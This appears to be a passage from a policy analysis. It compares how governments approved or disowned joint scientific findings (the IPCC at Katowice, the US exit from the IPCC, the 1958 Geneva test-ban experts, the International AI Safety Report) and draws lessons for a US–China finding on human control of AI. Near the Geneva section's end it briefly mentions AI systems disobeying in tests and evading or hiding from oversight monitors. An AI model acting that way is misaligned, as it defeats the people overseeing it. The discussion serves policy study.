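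Timing explains much of the fight, because governments were due to submit new or updated pledges by 2020 and the report said the existing ones fell short. If the conference "welcomed" the report, a small island state could tell a large emitter that they had both approved of the finding, whereas if the conference only "noted" it, the emitter could answer that it had just acknowledged receiving a document. Newsweek Pakistan's *U.N. talks falter as 'rogue nations' refuse to support alarming report* quotes the delegate from Saint Kitts and Nevis, who said the report had to be "mainstreamed into the U.N. process", and a Saudi negotiator, who called the dispute a warm-up for what was coming.

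Saudi Arabia defended its position by citing "limited literature and scientific uncertainties". It had made largely the same complaint in Songdo, where it accepted a compromise on how to describe knowledge gaps. Approval settled the wording of the summary but did not stop a government from repeating the argument in another forum.

#### The final wording and the referral to Bonn

Ministers took over in the second week and adopted a decision that welcomes "the timely completion" of the report rather than the report itself. *Time to Translate Research Findings on Global Warming of 1.5°C into Policy*, from the Institute for Global Environmental Strategies, criticizes the conference for having "merely" welcomed this. Judged on the verb alone, the decision was hardly better for the small islands than the compromise they and their allies had rejected a week earlier.

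In other paragraphs, the conference thanked the IPCC for providing the report, "reflecting the best available science", and invited governments to use the information in it in their discussions. The quoted phrase is easy to miss at the end of a sentence of thanks, but it is a stronger statement about the report's quality than "welcome" would have been. The four countries that had objected to "welcome" accepted it.

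The ministers also sent the report to the technical body's June 2019 session in Bonn, where the unfinished item from 8 December was due to return. They asked that session to consider how to strengthen scientific knowledge about the 1.5°C goal. In doing so, they treated the report as a basis for more research and did not ask governments whether they agreed with its findings.

China said little about the report in public during the second week. Its climate envoy, Xie Zhenhua, promised that his country would meet its climate commitment "100 percent", according to CGTN's *COP24* (2018). He was referring to the Paris Agreement, and China could keep that promise without taking a position on 1.5°C.

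### Did the approval count for anything?

A skeptic could conclude that approval meant nothing. People usually worry that a new administration will reject what an earlier one approved, but here the same administration approved the summary and disclaimed it on the same afternoon. It had taken part in the drafting all week and got some of what it wanted. If negotiating a text commits a government to it, that should have made the summary harder to disown. Saudi Arabia also approved the summary and then refused to welcome it. Neither government seems to have suffered much for this beyond bad press and angry speeches.

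There is also evidence that the approval held. The disclaimer did not change the summary's wording, and the United States did not try to withdraw its approval in Katowice. Its public doubts were about how new and limited some of the research was. The finding that existing pledges were inadequate stayed in the text, and the conference invited all governments to cite it. The 1.5°C goal had attracted little scientific interest before Paris. Hughes cites studies showing that the invitation to prepare the report, the report itself and its circulation made the goal a legitimate target for research and negotiation.

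It is difficult to say how much of that influence came from line-by-line approval. Hughes describes the effect of the whole process, starting with the request from Paris, and an independent report on the same question might have had much of the same effect. Press attention is even weaker evidence for the effect of approval. Climate Action Network counted more than 2,400 news articles worldwide, but they appeared before the launch, so they show that people were waiting for the report, not that government approval made them believe it.

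The evidence fits a more limited claim: approval fixed a text that governments already wanting to act could use, but it did not bind reluctant governments to anything outside the IPCC. Approval was still useful for climate change because more than 100 countries were prepared to support the report, while four were not.

A finding approved only by the United States and China would have no such reserve. Suppose both governments approve the sample sentence about human control of advanced AI, and one then adds that its approval does not imply endorsement of the specific findings. The sentence stays in the report, and researchers and other countries can quote it. But when the other government raises it in later talks, the first can reply that it approved the sentence as an account of what the report says and never endorsed the finding.

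The two governments could make this harder by deciding beforehand what approval means. They might state that each considers every approved sentence an accurate account of the evidence, and that any reservation must name a sentence and give a scientific reason. A blanket disclaimer would then contradict the terms of the approval. But approval would also commit each government to more, and one that wanted to keep the option of a disclaimer might refuse to begin. They could also avoid the Katowice problem by waiting before they ask for a declaration that "welcomes" the finding, since a request soon after approval gives a reluctant government an occasion to refuse in public.

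## The US retreat from jointly approved science since 2025

In 2018 the United States negotiated over an IPCC summary for a week, then distanced itself from the result. In February 2025 it did not attend the panel's meeting, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the panel. Anyone planning a joint finding on loss of control over AI therefore has to ask first whether the United States would send a delegation, and then whether approving the finding would bind it.

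### From Hangzhou to the withdrawal order

The IPCC met in Hangzhou, China, in late February 2025 to agree on outlines for its next three main reports. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) counts delegates from 124 member countries and describes the session as the first the United States had missed. The week before, Reuters (2025) reported that the Trump administration had issued a stop-work order to staff at the US Global Change Research Program and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration who dealt with one of the panel's working groups. An unnamed official told Scientific American that the administration had prevented the delegation from going (*Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*). Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of the working group on mitigation, was among those who stayed home.

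NASA also ended the contract for that group's technical support unit, the staff who help authors produce the report. A NASA spokesperson attributed this to guidance "to eliminate non-essential consulting contracts" (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*). The unit's ten employees kept their jobs but could no longer do IPCC work. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, said after the session that he had received "no formal communication from the US at all". The public record for February 2025 therefore consists mostly of statements from anonymous officials, the spokesperson's remark about the contract and the US absence from the session.

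The US withdrawal from international organizations is better documented. The Federal Register published Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026 as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), gives the total as 66 bodies, 31 of them UN entities. The list includes the IPCC and the UNFCCC, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026).

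The date the order took effect is harder to establish for the IPCC. IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations, UN Agencies* (2026) reports that Trump told agencies to take "immediate steps" to leave as soon as possible. IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026) defines leaving a UN entity as ending participation or funding. By that test, the United States had begun to leave the IPCC eleven months before the memorandum. Its formal membership status is less clear. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) still lists 195 member countries, unchanged from a year earlier, but the figure comes from a standard background paragraph.

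Keating and colleagues estimate that the United States has provided around 30% of voluntary contributions to the IPCC since 1988, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union. The first Trump administration cut these payments in 2017 but still sent negotiators to the 2018 session, and the United States later resumed them. The United States can therefore cut funding without withdrawing its delegation, and either step can be reversed. The panel's finances were already weak. In March 2026 Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, warned that spending had exceeded contributions for several years.

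### The environment report without a summary

Delegates at the Hangzhou session agreed on the outlines without the United States. Eight months later in Nairobi, the United States missed most of the meeting and then helped block the text.

The meeting was about UNEP's seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, a 1,210-page assessment by more than 300 experts. Every edition since 1997 had come with a summary for policymakers that governments negotiated line by line and approved by consensus. In late October 2025, they spent five days on the new summary and failed to agree. UNEP told AFP that this had never happened before (Taipei Times, 2025).

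Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment, told the BBC that the United States had skipped the meeting and joined by teleconference "at the very end". According to The Energy Mix's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* (2026), Watson said that US officials declared they "could not agree with most of the report". He took this to cover everything in it on climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. Participants gave SDG News a similar list, which also included the transition to clean energy, and said that the US role was decisive. Other oil-producing states also objected, and Watson blamed "a small number of countries". As a co-chair angry about the outcome, he was speaking as an advocate when he used the word "hijacked". But the US objections he describes were too broad for any redrafting to meet in the time left.

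The authors refused to weaken their findings, according to Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED*, and UNEP released the full report in December with no approved summary. UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook 7 Executive Summary* (2025), a short version of the report, carries a notice that its views are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect UNEP's. Andersen called the outcome regrettable but said the integrity of the report was not in question.

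In 2014, by contrast, IPCC governments cut the disputed figures on emissions and approved the rest of the summary. UNEP's authors kept all their findings but lost government approval for all of them, including any that no delegation had disputed. A US–China assessment could guard against this by letting governments approve each sentence separately, so that a dispute over one would not block the others. It could also give the scientists the right to publish their own summary if approval fails. A government would then gain less by blocking the text, because the findings would appear anyway, but the scientists would have less reason to look for wording that both governments can accept.

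### What Washington objects to

In Nairobi, the United States objected to findings. Most of the administration's written reasons for leaving international bodies are instead complaints about the institutions. It called the 66 organizations "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", and Brussels Signal's *US leaves 66 anti-American, useless or wasteful international organisations* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling them "anti-American, useless, or wasteful". A government could make these complaints about the IPCC and still accept that people are warming the planet.

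In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House goes further and accuses many of the bodies of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs that conflict with U.S. sovereignty". The complaint about "global governance" is an objection to the procedure itself, in which many governments jointly decide matters that Washington would rather decide alone.

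A bilateral text on AI would fare differently under each of these. If American officials thought a finding about loss of control was false, negotiating it bilaterally instead of at the UN would not help. The climate record gives little evidence of whether they would think it false, since none of the subjects they rejected in Nairobi concerned AI.

An objection to an institution is the easiest kind to get around, because the two governments could set up their own small expert group. But if they asked that group to approve a summary of the UN panel's report on AI, Washington might still reject the text because it came from the UN.

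The sovereignty objection is harder to judge. Trump's order followed a review of all the intergovernmental organizations and treaties to which the United States belongs. He chose to leave 66 of them, so his administration does not refuse every kind of joint work, although Rubio said the review was continuing. A description of the state of research by two governments is very different from global governance, but less so if other countries then cite it in support of global rules, which Trump rejected for AI in November 2026. A text that mentioned no other forum and proposed no rules would have the best chance of US acceptance, but it would be less useful to the countries that most want rules.

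Gina McCarthy, who advised President Biden on climate, argued that by leaving, the administration was giving up influence over decisions that affect the American economy. This is true of the IPCC, where US negotiators won changes to the text in 2018 that they could not have won if they had been absent. Her argument does not apply to a bilateral process. Nothing can pass there without the United States, so an administration could stay away without worrying about what would be approved in its absence.

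### China and the timetable

China has stayed in the IPCC, and it hosted the session that the United States missed. Its climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, opened the meeting by urging delegates to "adhere to the spirit of science". China also sided with those resisting the schedule for the next reports, a dispute that has held up the panel for almost three years.

The scientists who run the IPCC proposed finishing all three main reports by 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, which reviews collective progress under the Paris Agreement and ends late that year. In Hangzhou, more than 20 delegations urged the panel to adopt the schedule. Opponents said it left researchers in developing countries too little time to publish and their governments too little time to review drafts.

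Accounts differ on how hard China pushed for a revised schedule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists India, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and South Africa as wanting one, but reports only that China asked how the IPCC would keep in step with later stocktakes, which come every five years. Delegates told Climate Home News, however, that China, Saudi Arabia and India "strongly pushed back". Keating and colleagues also say the Chinese hosts wanted a later deadline, and Third World Network lists China among the countries worried about literature and review time. China may have made its case mainly in the huddle that took up most of the last day. The meeting ended with a deal to approve the outlines, start recruiting authors and leave the dates for later. Climate Home News credits the Chinese hosts with brokering the deal, while the Earth Negotiations Bulletin presents it as Skea's proposal.

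On other matters in Hangzhou, China took sides issue by issue rather than with a bloc. It supported plain-language overviews of the chapters on physical science, but India, Russia and Saudi Arabia opposed them and eventually got them removed. For the report on climate impacts, China questioned the need for a separate chapter on losses and damages. It then joined Saudi Arabia in asking that all references to legislation and legal aspects be removed from that chapter, saying these could politicize the report. Negotiators on AI could expect similar resistance to any sentence that connects loss of control with a legal duty or liability for harm.

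Skea left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the Bangkok session in March of the following year because he saw no sign of flexibility. China joined Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several African countries in insisting that delegates discuss it. That is hard to call obstruction, since the other governments wanted to postpone the discussion. Saudi Arabia warned that further delay could leave the panel without a budget. In Addis Ababa in October, governments failed for the sixth time to settle the schedule and did not agree on funding either. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, but not China, among the most vocal supporters of later publication.

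Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the timeline to four options. Two would complete all three reports by September or October 2028, one would complete them in February 2029, and the last, based on Saudi and Indian submissions, in July 2029. When the session resumed online in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on dates to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, said the panel could continue its work only "under very difficult conditions".

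Skea said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date have already got it without persuading anyone, because a consensus procedure favors whichever side benefits from delay.

The objections may still have been sincere. Skea said after the Hangzhou meeting that countries objected because they needed time to review drafts, and that the opposition had nothing to do with synchronizing the reports with the political process. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj instead blamed "political games". Luxembourg's delegate pointed out that the proposed schedule was not rushed compared with that of the Fifth Assessment Report. That is a fair reply to the claim of unusual haste, but it doesn't address the complaint that small research communities had struggled with earlier schedules too.

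The earliest and latest of the four options differ by ten months, which matters little in a science that measures trends over decades but would matter much more for AI. At the pace the UN's AI panel cites, the length of software tasks AI systems can complete would double about one and a half to two and a half times in that time. A finding on what monitoring can detect in current systems could be out of date before the two governments had agreed when to discuss it. They would need to set the approval date before drafting began, and perhaps a date on which the finding lapses unless they renew it.

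### Consequences for an approved AI finding

The case for government approval assumes that officials will find it hard to disown a sentence they have argued over. A government that sends no delegation has no such officials. Governments may approve future IPCC summaries without a US delegation present, and a US president could then truthfully say that his government had no part in them.

The IPCC can proceed without the United States because it needs agreement only among the governments that attend. Skea said that about 60 member countries miss every meeting and that in Hangzhou "nobody within the meeting mentioned the US absence". This rule is a strength for climate science, but it would be little help with AI if a global panel approved a finding on loss of control without the United States, since American companies build many of the most capable systems. In a bilateral process, the United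 States could block the finding by not appointing anyone.

The loss of federal scientists matters even if the United States sends a delegation. A delegation without specialists who have read the chapters can reject the whole text, as the United States did in Nairobi, or approve sentences that nobody in its capital understands and that the next official will disown. The cancellation of a single contract also stopped the work of ten people in NASA's support unit within days of a major session, which suggests that a joint assessment should not depend on staff employed by one government. Two small offices, one in each country and each with a full copy of the drafts, would be harder to shut down.

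American academics have kept working on IPCC reports. Skea told Inside Climate News that about 50 people from the United States were writing or reviewing the coming reports (*Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*). Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, said at the time of the Hangzhou meeting that there was "no blanket prohibition" on US scientists serving with the IPCC. Researchers can put themselves forward, and other countries, accredited observer organizations and the panel's own officers can nominate them. The IPCC admitted the California Institute of Technology as an observer in March 2026. These routes are narrower than the official one, through which the US government had nominated 250 scientists for a single report on cities, and authors may have to find their own travel money. Ko Barrett, the American serving as the panel's interim secretary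 in October 2026, came from the World Meteorological Organization and did not represent the US government.

American scientists can still help write the chapters, but they cannot approve a summary on their government's behalf. Their work would matter most if a later administration returned to the process, as the funding did after 2017, because it could begin negotiating from chapters that American scientists had helped to write. An AI assessment that researchers from both countries continued while their governments were unwilling to sign would give those governments a similar starting point, provided that the researchers kept it current enough to approve.

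## The 1958 Geneva experts' conference: rivals agree on technical findings before negotiating

In the summer of 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union tried the sequence now proposed for AI. Their experts settled whether anyone could catch a country that secretly broke a ban on nuclear tests, and ten weeks later their diplomats began negotiating on the basis of the answer. Washington had long refused to ban anything without a way to detect cheating, so President Dwight Eisenhower proposed technical talks. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that experts could not solve a political problem, then agreed in May.

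The conference ran in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The Western team came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the Eastern delegations came from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scoville, an adviser to the US delegation, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the other Eastern delegates only presented papers the Soviets had apparently written. The conference was in practice a negotiation between two sides, which makes it a closer model for Washington and Beijing than an IPCC session.

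### Who the experts were and what their governments told them

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) is the fullest history of the conference and draws on its records and interviews with most of the American scientists. It reports that officials chose the US team to balance views on a test ban. The chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was considered neutral, and Robert Bacher was mildly in favor. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted Edward Teller, a physicist and prominent opponent of a ban, but met so much resistance that he proposed Ernest Lawrence, who also opposed one. Lawrence fell ill during the conference.

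The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet team, which included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he did much to decide the Eastern position. The Americans brought three junior State Department officials.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the Americans' job "purely scientific" and expected them to need no political guidance. Their instructions were to seek a common understanding of each detection method and to outline possible monitoring systems. Nobody told them how large a secret explosion the United States could accept missing, although the size of any system depended on that. One of their few political instructions was to say "worldwide" and avoid naming China, because the system had to cover the Chinese mainland but Washington did not recognize the government there.

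### Agreement method by method

The Soviets began by asking for a commitment that a successful conference would lead to a test ban. The West refused, and after a short delay the Soviets dropped the demand. The experts then took the detection methods one at a time and wrote a short agreed text on what each could and could not do.

The experts easily agreed on how to detect tests by sound waves. The Soviets proposed long detection ranges based on theory. Overnight, three Western scientists analyzed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges, and the Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. Agreeing on how to collect radioactive debris took weeks, because the West wanted to use aircraft and the Soviets feared spying. They settled on flights in which each country would use its own planes over its own territory, along routes fixed in advance, with foreign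 observers on board. This was the only wording that the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

Underground explosions were the hardest problem. They release no debris if they are deep enough, so the only signal that travels far is ground shaking, which earthquakes also produce. To tell the two apart, the experts relied on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, while an earthquake usually pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Their only direct evidence was an American test in Nevada in September 1957, called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT).

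How many monitoring stations, or control posts, the system needed depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Three designs came up.

| Design | Control posts | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | Identifies 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons, 90% at 20 kilotons (Western estimate) |
| American calculation | About 650 | Identifies 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
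| British proposal, adopted | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Recognizes about 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons, and few at 1 kiloton |

Fisk suggested a report that listed all three designs with their strengths and limits, but Fedorov would accept only one design. For six days Fisk tried to find out from Washington whether the British design carried an acceptable risk. He got no answer, but the two sides still agreed on that design.

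The experts concluded that it was "technically feasible" to set up "a workable and effective control system", with stated limitations. The system would have a good chance of identifying explosions in the air down to one kiloton. It would be unable to rule out explosions as the cause of 20 to 100 underground tremors a year, each equivalent to about five kilotons. An international team could inspect the sites of those tremors, but the experts did not settle who would decide to send one.

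### Both governments accept the report

On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower called the finding all the more important because Soviet experts shared it. He offered to negotiate a treaty "on the basis of the experts' report" and to stop testing for a year once talks began. A week later Khrushchev attacked the American conditions but said his government agreed with all the conclusions and recommendations on control. Both governments asked the United Nations to circulate the experts' report, according to the UN's *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958). Neither issued a disclaimer like the one the United States attached to the 1.5°C report sixty years later. The treaty talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

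### The new data of January 1959

The United States kept testing until the day before the talks. Two of its last underground shots in Nevada, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), gave seismologists enough data to check the experts' work. They concluded that stations needed a clearer signal to read the first movement, and that Rainier had shaken the ground less than they had thought, with a magnitude of 4.06 instead of 4.25. Their original estimate had left out three nearby stations that recorded nothing.

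The correction was smaller than the margin of error, but it mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones. If a bomb of a given size shakes the ground less than previously thought, many more natural tremors resemble it. By the new estimate, the agreed system could reliably identify underground explosions only if they were about 20 kilotons or larger, up from 5, and it would leave at least ten times as many tremors unidentified.

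American diplomats gave the data to the Soviets on 5 January 1959 without proposing what to do about it. Jacobson and Stein explain that several State Department officials thought the US government could not agree on a reasonable proposal. Eisenhower wanted to tell the truth, and opponents of a ban would probably have leaked the results anyway. James Wadsworth, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the news "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

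Tsarapkin refused to reopen the report. He argued that new information could always turn up, that political talks needed a fixed basis, and that the control organization, once established, could deal with the data. These arguments suited Moscow, but they were reasonable, and the American estimates did change again. By 1962, better records had lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 from about 600 a year to 170.

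In March 1959 the negotiators agreed on a revision rule that required a review of the monitoring system two years after a treaty took effect. The rule provided no way to revise a finding that was already in dispute before any treaty was in force.

### The second technical group splits

The Soviet Union agreed to new technical talks in November 1959. Technical Working Group II met 21 times before it broke up on 18 December. Fisk and Fedorov again led their delegations, but the Soviet scientists apparently could not accept any text that made detection look harder than it had looked in 1958. Barth, who read the verbatim records, writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a binding legal document.

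Much of the argument was about how to convert an explosion's yield into a seismic magnitude. The Americans fitted M = 3.65 + log Y to their data, where M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. The Soviets left out readings they considered unreliable and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 under the American formula and 4.2 under the Soviet one. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than such an explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, and the Soviets' final estimate was 3,000.

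Neither formula held up well. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) cites later measurements that give a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada, halfway between the two formulas' answers, and about 4.45 at the main Soviet test site, above both. The relation between yield and magnitude depends on the local rock, and the three tests behind the American analysis had all taken place in one kind of rock at one site.

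The delegations also discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 report described the seismograph differently. The only American at the conference who was fluent in Russian had left before the final texts were ready. The Americans had an instrument built to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake struck within eight hours, and the American instrument recorded the first movement much better. The Soviets still maintained that data from the wrong instrument did not count.

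Earlier in the meetings, the Americans had presented a theory that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a very large underground cavity, which would reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, helped present it and had to admit that his own 1958 calculation, which seemed to rule this out, was wrong. The Soviets eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

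The group agreed on possible improvements to the equipment and attached three separate national statements on the rest. Barth finds that the American and Soviet scientists divided entirely by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. The British statement is a partial exception to this East–West split, since it supported most of the American conclusions but differed on magnitudes and the number of earthquakes.

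The new data had stalled the talks for most of a year. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the US delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that uncertainty about how many small earthquakes occur was larger than the whole change caused by the data. He thought Americans had overemphasized that change.

### The treaty without underground tests

The negotiations continued despite the split. In early 1960 the diplomats worked around it by considering a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Soviets accepted that threshold on condition that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests. The two sides never agreed on inspections. By early 1963 President John F. Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

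The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests and set up no monitoring system. Richards and Zavales say the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a complete ban, but a shared estimate might not have been enough to secure one. The Soviets regarded inspectors as spies, and Kennedy would have struggled to get a complete ban through the Senate. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

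### Was the conference a success?

Scoville thought so. He counted three major Soviet concessions: sampling flights, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil and the principle of inspection. He also wrote that Western delegates who had expected a Soviet plan to cheat were persuaded by the conference that they were wrong. But he had taken part in the work he was judging, and he does not discuss the later data. Teller and other critics called the conference a propaganda victory for Moscow and complained that the experts had ignored deliberate evasion. The experts had discussed evasion, but their report mentioned it only in passing.

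Jacobson and Stein are critical for a different reason. They suspect that the scientists advising Eisenhower let their hopes for a more orderly world make their technical advice too confident. They also find it inconsistent that the experts recommended no system for explosions at very high altitude because they had no data, but recommended one for underground explosions based on a single test.

The experts' optimistic technical finding in 1958 proved closer to the truth than the correction that later undermined it. According to Richards and Zavales, the network the experts recommended would have performed about ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963. One American seismologist had testified in 1959 that at least 100 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, the actual number had turned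 out to be about zero.

The conference had limited political success. It led the two governments to start negotiating within weeks, which years of argument about disarmament had failed to do. But after the second group failed, Washington lost faith in the method. When the United States had new seismic results to present in 1962, it briefed other delegations informally and did not want another joint technical group.

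### Why it worked, why it broke, and how far AI is similar

The experts could agree in 1958 because their question was narrow and its answers could be measured in kilotons and kilometers. They could also bargain over those numbers, since a less sensitive system needed fewer posts. Vague instructions helped the Americans agree quickly, but the resulting report carried risks that Washington had never decided to accept. By late 1959 both governments knew what they stood to lose from each number, and the same scientists could no longer bargain over them.

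The evidence was also lopsided. Only the United States had tested deep underground, so every correction came from the side that wanted more inspections. The Soviets had reason to be suspicious, but they could check some of the evidence themselves. Seismic waves cross borders, so Soviet stations had recorded the American tests, and the Soviets brought some of those records to Geneva.

Unlike the Geneva experts, negotiators on AI would have no unit like the kiloton for measuring the risk of losing control. Researchers can count how often a system disobeys in a test, but the count depends on the test, and no accepted formula converts it into a chance of losing control outside the laboratory. Two delegations could disagree about such evidence, as researchers already do, without being able to measure how far apart they are. Foreign scientists also could not record from a distance what an unreleased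 system does inside a company's data center. A joint expert group would have to rely on systems that both sides can examine, or persuade companies to give it access to others.

The sample sentence about human control of AI has the advantage of being harder to overturn than the 1958 report. The Geneva finding was that control of a test ban was feasible, which bad news could disprove. Only a breakthrough in safety would make it false that "current methods cannot guarantee" control of AI. A more useful finding, for example that a certain kind of monitoring catches most attempts to evade oversight, would be as fragile as the one from Geneva. A single new way of hiding could undermine it, as the underground cavity undermined the seismic network.

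Before approving anything, the two governments would need a rule for revising findings of that kind. It could state which results would trigger a review, require both sides to share the underlying data, and keep the rest of the text in force during the review. The experts could also describe several options and their limits, as Fisk wanted, so that new evidence would change the estimates without invalidating the only agreed plan. Someone fluent in both English and Chinese should stay until the final texts are finished.

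## The International AI Safety Report: government nominees without government approval

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union picked the experts and accepted their report within days. Governments have a much smaller role in the International AI Safety Report. They can nominate an adviser, but they are not asked to accept the finished report. When the United States was no longer on the list of nominating countries in 2026, it did not have to name any finding it disagreed with.

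### Who writes the report and who has the last word

The report began with the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025, and the second edition came out in February 2026. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host.

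The UK government cited the IPCC as an inspiration when it announced the report's guiding principles. It adopted the IPCC's commitment to being comprehensive and objective, but not government approval. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Each country invited to Bletchley may nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The chair seeks consensus among the panel and decides alone if that fails. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. A nominee with a complaint like Saudi Arabia's in Madrid could therefore have it noted but could not use it to delay the text.

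Britain wrote those procedures for the first report and planned to review them before later ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a slightly different division of authority for the 2026 edition, in which the writing team of more than 30 people "jointly had full discretion" under the chair's leadership. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. Senior advisers, the panel, companies and civil society organizations then commented on a consolidated draft, and the writers used the comments "where appropriate".

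Americans and Chinese also contribute without going through their governments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company is listed as a reviewer of the 2026 one. Two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers to both editions.

### What a place on the list commits a country to

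The 2026 edition introduces the list of nominating countries with a disclaimer that the Expert Advisory Panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. A second disclaimer says that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported its development.

The first disclaimer, the sentence about technical feedback, was added after the first full edition. That edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), names every nominee and their employer in its list of contributors, under a heading that identifies them as government nominees. The sentence appears in the October 2025 update on capabilities and their implications for risk and in the November update on technical safeguards, both published by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) under the main title *International AI Safety Report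 2025*. By February 2026, the report itself named only the countries, and a web page listed the individuals.

A listed country has therefore agreed to very little, and even its nominee may disagree with the published text. In July 2025 the UK government asked for slightly more in its notice on the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, which says that members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". That is the nominee's job, and a government could let its nominee give talks about the report even if the government disagreed with it.

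The report's publicity has not always matched its disclaimers. The press release for the October update, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), called the report "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The February release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), described it as backed by a panel with nominees from those countries and organizations. The February wording is accurate, but the October wording could have alarmed a government that had read the disclaimer and thought it was only lending an expert.

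Governments can publicly support the report without approving its findings. French and British ministers wrote a foreword to the 2025 edition, and a British and an Indian minister each wrote one for the 2026 edition. The Indian minister used his to call for fair access to computing power and data, a political demand he could make without changing any finding. Other governments keep more distance. The *International AI safety report 2026* page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names the country's nominee and describes the report as the work of independent experts.

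### The American and Chinese nominees

The American nominee for the 2025 edition was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The edition came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after President Trump took office, so Khan did almost all his work on it under President Biden. The July 2025 list still had an American nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. In November the second update still counted 30 countries on the panel, although it may have repeated earlier wording. The 2026 edition lists 29, the same countries as in January 2025 except for the United States.

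Bengio confirmed at the time that the United States had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment, and the US government does not appear to have explained the decision since. The timing suggests that the refusal was part of the wider US retreat from international bodies, because Trump had ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organizations less than four weeks earlier. But American officials had read the drafts, so they may also have objected to something in them.

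The published procedures do not ask anyone to sign, so "signing" is an odd term to use. Washington seems to have treated being listed as support, despite a disclaimer meant to prevent that reading. The State Department had reasoned similarly about the word "welcome" in Katowice. If Washington did read the list this way, a disclaimer alone would probably not persuade this administration to put its name next to a finding.

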